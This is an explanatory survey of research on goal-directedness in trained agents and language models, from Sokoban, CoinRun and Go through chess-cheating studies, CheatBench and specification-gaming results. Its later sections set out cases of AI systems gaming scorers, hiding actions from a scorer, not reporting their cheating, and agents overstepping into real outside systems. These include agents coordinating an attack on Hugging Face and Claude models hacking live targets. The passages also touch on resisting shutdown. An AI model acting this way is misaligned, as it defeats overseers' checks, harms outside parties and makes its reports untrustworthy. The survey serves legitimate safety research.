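Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes networks that learned the game from reward alone, without a search procedure or a model of the rules. The best of them behaved as if they were planning, and solved more levels when researchers made them compute for longer. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports similar behaviour in a much smaller version, which also tends to pace about during a level.

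A large set of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for the plan itself. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate predictions of the network's later moves when the researchers made it wait for five steps before acting. In some levels, the arrows first followed an obvious route that wouldn't work and then switched to a longer one that would.

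The arrows might still have been a by-product that played no part in the choice of moves. To find out, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and 200 more in which a box could. The network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes:

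| Layer edited | Player, trained probe | Player, random probe | Box, trained probe | Box, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network carried out the plan the researchers had drawn for it, so the arrows do affect its behaviour. The first-layer results for boxes are less convincing, because random patterns also worked in almost a third of cases.

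*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of this type builds its plan. The network's activations form stacks of grids, called channels, that line up with the board. In 59 of these, the path channels, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

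The network's method resembles the planning driver's in the example town, except that it works from both ends. It extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so another can replace it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with higher values suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their account by multiplying the parameters that extend routes by 1.4. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but with this change it solved a 40 by 40 board.

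Taufeeque and colleagues say that their network settles whether learned optimisers that act in an environment exist. The evidence that it searches is very good, but it is less clear that it has an objective of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires. The values in the path channels work roughly like scores for possible moves, but they don't reflect a route's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. The network prefers short routes only because they join up first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this quirk to make it take the longer of two paths. Its internal standard therefore differs from the training reward, though so far the difference has been harmless.

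### The coin and the corner

In Sokoban, the objective and whatever the network pursues nearly always coincide. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tried to separate them in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). *Goal misgeneralisation* means a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in conditions unlike its training. The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The coin gave the only reward, and in training it was always at the far right, next to a wall.

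When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it hadn't lost its skill at the game. The coin had a little influence, because the agent missed it less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible.

The agent might have been pursuing the end of the level, or it might just have had a habit of moving right. The researchers tested this with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent that wanted to reach the wall, or the usual place for coins, should have stopped there, but this one carried on to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. That looks more like a habit than a goal, and the rule "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" would explain almost everything the agent did, including its skill with obstacles.

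The training method also used a second output, the *critic*, to predict future reward. Its prediction was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, with no discernible effect from the coin. The agent nevertheless ran straight past that spot, so its behaviour did not match the critic's prediction.

The maze experiments are better evidence of a wrong goal. A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. A mouse that always moved up or right would eventually get stuck in a dead end, so repeatedly reaching the corner in new mazes requires navigating.

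In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. During training, the game had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test, it had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it had already collected.

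The keys were a means to an end, as a queen is in chess, but the agent kept pursuing them after they had stopped being useful. By contrast, when AlphaZero played a version of chess that lets players capture their own pieces, it sometimes gave up its queen for nothing in games it was already winning. The difference probably comes from training. AlphaZero must have played many positions in which an extra piece made no difference, while the other agent rarely had more keys than it needed.

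Varying the training slightly, by placing the coin at random in 2% of levels, made CoinRun agents much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. An agent described in *CoinRun* (2023) trained only with coins at the right, but it kept learning in the new levels without any information about reward and reportedly learned to pursue the coin. These results support the view that developers can correct a mistaken proxy if they think of a situation where the proxy and the objective differ, which is easy in a video game with one coin.

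### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five area at the top right. They ran the network in about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71% of them. So neither "wants cheese" nor "wants the corner" describes this network well by itself.

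Which one it pursued depended partly on the maze. Using three measures of distance, the researchers correctly predicted in 82% of cases whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. A mouse that planned its route should ignore straight-line distance, which takes no account of walls, but this one seems to have been more likely to go to cheese that was close by that measure.

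Mini and colleagues found 11 channels about halfway through the network that tracked the cheese's position. They chose one channel and raised a single activation in it, out of 32,768 at that stage. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit didn't work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the usual path to the corner.

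To check that the channels represented the cheese's position, they replaced the contents of all 11 with those from a different maze. The mouse's most likely choice at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with some other information. Moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than any of the edits, which suggests that other parts of the network track it too.

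The network represents a place and uses that representation to choose where to go, so it has a represented goal, which is much more than a habit. But the goal affects its behaviour only in some circumstances, and it competes with a tendency, left over from training, to head for the corner.

The order in which a network learns its goals also matters. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross or a black ring, most of them on one object and then on a second. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in mazes covering 276 pairs, nearly all of which were new to it. They tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a single score. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted with 89.7% accuracy which object the agent would reach more often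 in the remaining quarter.

Nothing in the training required such consistency. A simple attraction to certain shapes and colours would also produce a stable ranking, so the ranking doesn't show that the agents had worked out what they wanted. More worryingly, features of the first object stayed attractive after training on the second, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects did share a feature, the agent learned to value it strongly and the second object's other feature much less.

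The evidence is mixed on whether anyone could predict which proxy a network will learn. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But a mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so colour mattered more there. However, Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, and it did well even on kinds of training they hadn't used to fit it. The outcome may therefore follow rules that researchers can learn from experiments, even if it is hard to guess in advance.

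### Go programs that lose to weak players

All these agents went wrong in conditions unlike their training, but the program KataGo did so at Go, under the rules it had trained on. KataGo learned much as AlphaZero did and plays far better than any human. Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but in the game it could only place stones or pass. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture.

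Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games against this opponent. It lost 95.7% of games when it simulated 4,096 continuations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate it is much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when it simulated ten million. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

This doesn't show that KataGo has no desire to win. It seems to misjudge the safety of its stones, much as Bennett's animal misjudges its situation when it snaps at bark. But self-play prepared KataGo for fewer kinds of obstacle than its record against strong players would suggest. More search helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the search relies on the same network's evaluations.

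The weakness has been hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-built positions that showed the problem, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with other versions of the same ring. An observer who says that KataGo wants to win will predict its results against ordinary opponents very well but will be wrong about most of its games against such an attacker.

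### A sacrifice found and then dropped

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts a method for reading off the move that Leela's network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. In one puzzle, queen moves ranked highest at first, before any information had passed between squares. Captures ranked highest after the next layers, then checks, and the correct knight sacrifice came first only in the final output.

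In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the winning move first, but the final output ranks a different move higher. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They selected puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 forgotten ones, alongside 23,601 that the network solved. The network's look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination was unusually important in these too, and a probe could still identify the third move up to 79% of the time.

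In an ordinary collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of those with forgotten solutions involved sacrificing material, compared with 26% of the solved ones. The figure is 87.3% for the 8,648 selected puzzles, but selecting hard puzzles favours sacrifices, so the first comparison is fairer. In about two thirds of the selected puzzles, the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one that neither captured nor gave check.

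The researchers suspected a general preference for safe play. They measured how much each layer's favoured moves improved king safety or reduced the opponent's threats, and found that the late layers tended to favour safer moves. When they adjusted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In the ordinary collection, it solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Adjustments in random directions helped far less. The preference for safety therefore causes many of these failures. Sandmann and colleagues haven't shown how the network implements this preference, and they ran these tests on only one network.

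The training objective doesn't seem to cause these failures. When the researchers took the search used in Leela's training and ran it on the forgotten puzzles, it put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. Caution presumably works well in most ordinary games, and the network also plays cautiously in the rare positions where doing so gives up a win.

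Leela's network also has an output that predicts the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network ranked first. As with the CoinRun agent and its critic, the part of the system that selects actions passes up an outcome that another part rates higher. There may be no single answer to what such a network wants.

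These puzzles involve sacrifices of any piece, so they don't measure how strongly the network favours keeping its queen in particular. They do suggest that two things protect a queen in a trained player. One is look-ahead, which favours keeping or giving up the queen depending on which helps to win. The other is a general caution that training built up because it usually helps, and that sometimes prevails even after the look-ahead has found a win. With enough search, the full engine still plays the winning sacrifice, but it needs more search than it would if it used the move suggestions from the second-to-last layer. "It wants to win" is therefore a good description of the whole engine, but someone playing against the network alone could sometimes do better by expecting it to be cautious.

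## Do language models pursue outcomes as the argument predicts?

A chess engine can only choose chess moves, so its inaction off the board is weak evidence of what it would do if it could act in other ways. In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, asked language models to beat Stockfish and let them work on the computer that was running the game. Some models altered the game instead of playing it out.

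Palisade tested seven models, with hundreds of trials for each, according to TIME. None could match Stockfish at chess, so they had almost no chance of winning by ordinary play. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five didn't try unless the researchers gave them hints. They included o1, a more powerful model that OpenAI released a few months after o1-preview.

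The researchers also gave the models a place to write out their reasoning. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote there that its task was to win, but "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

### Three readings of a rigged game

The model may have wanted the outcome. It was steering towards a win, much as a chess engine does, but unlike an engine it could win without outplaying its opponent.

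The model may instead have been obeying the user too literally. The user had asked it to win a game that it could hardly win by playing chess alone, and had given it access to the machine. On this reading, the model wanted to win only as a means of doing what the user asked, and would stop wanting to win as soon as the user no longer wanted it to.

The model may instead have been acting out of habit. OpenAI and DeepSeek trained o1-preview and R1 with large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding. If bypassing a check sometimes earned a reward, training would have strengthened that behaviour. A chess game run from a computer's files may have been similar enough to those problems to trigger it. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that training models to solve difficult challenges trains them "to be relentless".

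The note about winning fairly sounds like obedience, because in it the system checks what the wording of the task permits. But a system that already wanted to win might write the same note as an excuse.

The effect of the prompt is just as hard to interpret. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com, reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time when the researchers told them that Stockfish was "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". This description implies that normal play won't win, but it doesn't permit cheating. We would expect a system that wanted to win to look for another way. However, an obedient system might also take the description as a hint that the user wanted something other than chess.

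The tendency to cheat was easy to change, whatever caused it. o1-preview cheated more often in Palisade's preliminary tests than in later ones. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, suspected that OpenAI had tightened the model's restrictions, and perhaps gone further with o1. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had removed a general tendency to cheat or only stopped the cheating in this sort of test.

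### Changing one sentence

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a more recent chess experiment with newer models. The original prompt asked the models to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". When Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to ask for a demonstration of "chess ability with other players", the models cheated much less often.

The new sentence changes the goal as well as clarifying the user's expectations, because a player can use borrowed moves to beat an algorithm but not to demonstrate ability. A model that wanted whatever outcome the prompt named would therefore cheat less, just as an obedient one would, so the drop in cheating is weaker evidence for obedience than it looks.

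A better test keeps the goal the same and adds only a prohibition. Phan and colleagues did this in other tasks by adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to submit one's own work. These instructions often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Obedience can't easily explain why a model still cheats after the user has forbidden it.

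CheatBench covers ten kinds of work. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest effort and leaves a way to cheat within reach. In the board games, the model starts from a favourable position in chess or Go against another model, and cheats if it tries to get help from an engine. These are the percentages of cheating for six of the nine models:

| Model | Board games | Professional documents | Software engineering | Average of all ten |
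|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 100 | 10 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 55 | 0 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 40 | 5 | 75 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 55 | 15 | 78 |

GPT-6 Sol cheated in every document task and in none of the software tasks, while Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games. If each model had one strong want for high scores, we would expect it to take shortcuts in most kinds of work. The uneven pattern fits habits that training has strengthened in some kinds of work and removed from others. This evidence is not conclusive, because the tasks also differ in how hard the honest work is and how tempting the shortcut looks. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low cheating score shows only that a model passed up the particular opportunities they had planned.

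One of their examples is hard to reconcile with any settled aim. Claude Opus 5 was designing proteins for what it had been told was a test of its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work and would design its own, but in the next step it opened the colleague's file.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in its tests of what models can do, and that the models did not reliably report it.

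### Does reinforcement learning teach the habit?

If cheating is a habit that training has rewarded, models should cheat more after reinforcement learning than before. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and the same model after further training in reasoning, which included reinforcement learning.

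The researchers used eight situations in which an action that nobody intended would earn a high score. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording invalid sales. In another, one of the assistant's tasks is missing from its file, and it can pass an automatic check by inventing an answer.

The further-trained model exploited these situations more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding tasks and 43% in the others. A habit should be strongest in situations like those in training, which for these models included many coding problems. But the rate also rose in the other tasks, which suggests that the models learned something more general too. Some of the increase may come from skill, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to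 cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. If a model's reasoning is mostly well-meaning, more of it should reduce impulsive cheating, but it might increase deliberate cheating. All six models they tested cheated more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, though the difference was clear in only three. But the two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it, so some of the cheating seems to need no deliberation.

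### How hard do models try?

A cheating model looks single-minded, but in ordinary tasks many models don't even use the abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this with simulated blocks. Their score compares a model's actual result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

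Suppose a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Choosing at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model measures blocks well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm tower instead, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, would also give a low score to a system that tried hard but lacked skill.

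To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested it on each part of the job separately. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several and average them. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step in building something than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so.

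Most of the eight models scored below the maximum on at least some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, so effort seems to be a fairly stable characteristic of a model.

The models also coped with setbacks. In one task, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all the ability they had shown in the separate tests.

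Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may well pursue goals more strongly. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how strongly a model pursues a goal given in its prompt. A model that takes too few measurements might be weakly goal-directed, or it might be pursuing another goal from its training, such as keeping its answers short.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Then they repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events each would prefer.

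They fitted each model's choices with a formula that gives every event *x* an average value μ and a spread σ:

P(model prefers *x* to *y*) = Φ( (μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²) )

Φ turns the result into a probability. If two events have the same average value, the model should choose each half the time. If their averages differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, it should choose the better one 84% of the time. The formula fits well only if most of the choices follow a single ranking.

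It fitted the more capable models better. The researchers also looked for circular preferences, like those of the trader who kept paying to swap fruit. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. Larger models also tended to value some situations according to what those situations were likely to lead to, as one would expect of instrumental wants.

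Choosing between two sentences has no consequences for a model, so a consistent ranking might have little to do with what the model does. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time. The fitted values therefore predict many of these models' answers to open questions, but the test didn't measure what the models would do.

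Some researchers doubt that such questions measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested surveys that try to measure which culture's values a model holds. They examined whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and whether answers on a few issues predict answers on others. They concluded that the methods have serious limitations, since a model's apparent values can shift with how a question is asked.

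Both findings can be true. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so their method records a model that always picks the first option as indifferent. Averaging this way can reveal a real ranking even when individual answers are unreliable. But a model acts on one prompt at a time, and its average preference over many wordings may be a poor guide to how it responds to any one of them.

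### A wrong goal or noise?

A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would fail in the same way each time, whereas a confused one would fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this contrast to sort the errors of several models. They ran each model many times on the same question and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

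On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, the models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even among runs on the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger models in one family were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were about as coherent as smaller models or less so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they improved faster at identifying the target than at moving towards it consistently.

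Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. MIRI and others expect instead that systems will look more goal-directed as they get better at long tasks. But the tasks Hägele and colleagues used had clear right answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They expect bias to matter more where there is such a mismatch, the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

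Their measure also has a limitation that Palisade's experiment brings out. Count each trial as 1 if the model cheats and 0 if it doesn't, with 0 as the right answer. For a model that cheats with probability *p*, the division is

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and incoherence is 1 − *p*. For o1-preview, with *p* at 0.37, it is 63%, and for R1 it is 89%. By this measure most of their cheating is noise. Yet in a trial where o1-preview did cheat, it noticed that it was losing, looked for another way to win and carried it out. A model can be inconsistent from one run to the next and still pursue an outcome very persistently within a run. Ensembling, which means combining the answers from several attempts, would remove much of the inconsistency on a quiz, but nobody can average away an attack that has already happened.

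### What were the agents after in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' messages and reasoning, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

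The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an exercise that was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. METR concludes that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. They had already found a way to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove success, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

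This looks a lot like steering towards an outcome. The agents aimed for a passing score, believed that something stood in the way, and spent days trying different ways round it. They were wrong about the scorer, which strengthens the case because it shows that they acted on their beliefs about the obstacle. Obedience is a much weaker explanation, since the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

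Wanting a passing score for themselves doesn't explain everything the agents did, though. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others useful information. They did so partly because they had little to lose. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for others that had nearly used up their budget, and argued that an agent that had already seen its code in the wrong way could no longer score. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers", so some may have been doing what another agent asked.

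Many agents looked for ways to disguise their recorded actions from the scorer, but they discussed the deception openly in their reasoning and seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read it. A careful planner would have worried about both, so habit may explain the difference. METR isn't sure of the reason but suggests that training may have taught the agents to disregard this risk, because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what models write in their reasoning.

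The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied on AI to read most of the material. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, which is what one would most need to know to judge whether it reflects a want or a habit.

### Tasks pursued past the warning signs

In September 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task.

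The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1% that way.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with changes. At one point in the incident, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of replays, the same as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never went ahead with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

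Mythos 5 stopped when it read a plain statement that the target was real, so it did not want to finish the exercise no matter what. Its behaviour fits obedience better, because the user had asked for an attack and said that the target was simulated. But an obedient assistant that cared about the user's intentions would also have paid attention to weaker signs that the target was real, whereas Mythos 5 tended to interpret doubtful evidence in whatever way let it continue.

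Another set of replays suggests why. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already been following it.

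Momentum is different from wanting an outcome. A chess engine switches to a better plan when it finds one, however many moves it has already made toward the old one. Momentum is also not quite the same as the habit that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it directly. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

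The assessment also gives a reason not to trust a model's account of itself. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later weakened that claim because the evidence that the models believed this was mostly their own statements.

### Telling the readings apart

Researchers have also reported models resisting shutdown, but critics reply that the instructions in these tests often didn't make clear whether finishing the task or accepting shutdown should come first. As with the chess result, a single prompt isn't enough to establish whether models pursue outcomes as the argument predicts.

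A better experiment would put one model in a losing game, give it the means to alter the result, and change one thing at a time. The three readings predict different results:

| Change | If it wants to win | If it obeys too literally | If it has a trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says that only legal play counts | Still cheats if it expects to get away with it | Stops | Stops if training included similar bans |
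| The user asks for a draw | Still tries to win | Alters the game to get a draw | Does whatever passed similar checks in training |
| The user says halfway through that the result no longer matters | Keeps trying to win | Stops | May continue for a few turns |
| The game looks nothing like a training task | Cheats as before | Cheats as before | Cheats less |

Asking the model for a draw is especially useful because wanting to win and obeying the user then lead to different results on the board. The model still has just as much reason to cheat, since a draw against Stockfish is nearly as hard to get as a win.

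A model might also want a high score instead of a win, as the agents in July seemed to. Researchers could test for this by displaying a score that didn't match the board and seeing which of the two the model tried to change. They could also vary the stakes, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does with prompts that go as far as telling the model that another will replace it if it doesn't win. If that threat increased cheating, the model might care about its own survival, but it might also have taken the threat as a sign of how badly the user wanted a win.

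Behavioural tests are less informative when the model can recognise them, because a model that wanted to win and knew that researchers were watching might behave exactly like an obedient one. So far, recognising tests doesn't seem to explain much of the behaviour in CheatBench, where models that voiced suspicion of a test cheated no less than the others. It may matter more as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour then becomes weaker evidence of good aims, because a system with bad aims can benefit from behaving well.

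Researchers could instead look inside the model, as they did when they redirected the maze-solving mouse. Mazeika and colleagues have taken the first step with language models by training probes that predict a model's preferences from its activations. To show that a model cheats because it wants to win, researchers would have to identify activations that represent winning, change them to represent a draw, and find that the model then rigged the game for a draw even though it was still instructed to win.

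## Do a language model's apparent wants come from optimisation or from imitation?

Before developers reward a language model for doing anything, they train it to predict human writing, which is full of people who want to win, cheat when they are losing and fear death. This suggests another possible explanation for o1-preview's rigged chess game. The model may have been playing the part of someone who would cheat, without training ever having given it a want to win. The chess engine and the peacock can't help us judge this explanation, because AlphaZero's parameters started out random and neither it nor the peacock began by imitating anyone.

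### What each stage of training could add

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, rewards only good guesses about the next word. To guess well in a story, a model has to keep track of what the characters want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by a pretrained model at Anthropic. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A model that can continue this story can represent both people's ambitions, but it has no reason to share either. After pretraining, then, a model can imitate almost any want but has no obvious want of its own.

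Training a model as an assistant could make one set of wants the default. Developers format text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's lines, and reinforce the helpful ones. This refines an ability the model already has. Earlier researchers got a rudimentary assistant from a pretrained model just by showing it fourteen sample conversations and letting it continue.

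Reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding rewards results, so it could make a model steer towards outcomes in ways that don't come from any character it imitates. Reinforcement learning did produce such steering in AlphaZero, which was trained on no text. But a language model can already imitate many people who plan and persist, and adjusting one of those imitations may be easier for gradient descent than building a new planner. Marks and colleagues compare this with evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones for different vertebrates instead of growing a second set.

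### Wants that belong to a character

According to the *persona selection model*, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. On this view, the wants belong to the character, as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. Marks and colleagues don't present the idea as new. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introduction to the idea, recommends two earlier essays, "Simulators" by the pseudonymous writer janus and "the void" by nostalgebraist.

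If this account is right, rewarding an answer should make the model more like the sort of character who would give that answer, in other situations too. Training the model on facts about the character should also affect its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although they had never shown it an example of this.

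Some of what assistants write is hard to explain as a product of reward. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, while running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Developers had no reason to reward these remarks, but a human character might well make them.

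Evidence also comes from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o that had learned to misbehave, researchers found a pattern of activations that made the behaviour worse when strengthened and better when suppressed. The same pattern appears when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. In another study, fewer than 1% of the patterns examined were new after assistant training. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may unfairly favour their account, since patterns left over from pretraining may be easier for people to recognise.

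### Whose wants are they?

On an *interpretationist* view such as Dennett's, a system wants something if attributing that want to it helps to predict its behaviour, even if the want began as imitation. On this view, a chatbot that keeps finding ways to help its users wants to help them, just as AlphaZero wants to win.

The harder problem is deciding which system to interpret. The same network can write as a helpful assistant or as a villain, depending on what users ask for, so "the network wants to help" would predict its behaviour badly. "The Assistant wants to help" predicts better, but only while the network is writing as the Assistant. To credit the network itself with a want, an interpretationist should look for something it steers towards whichever character it is writing as.

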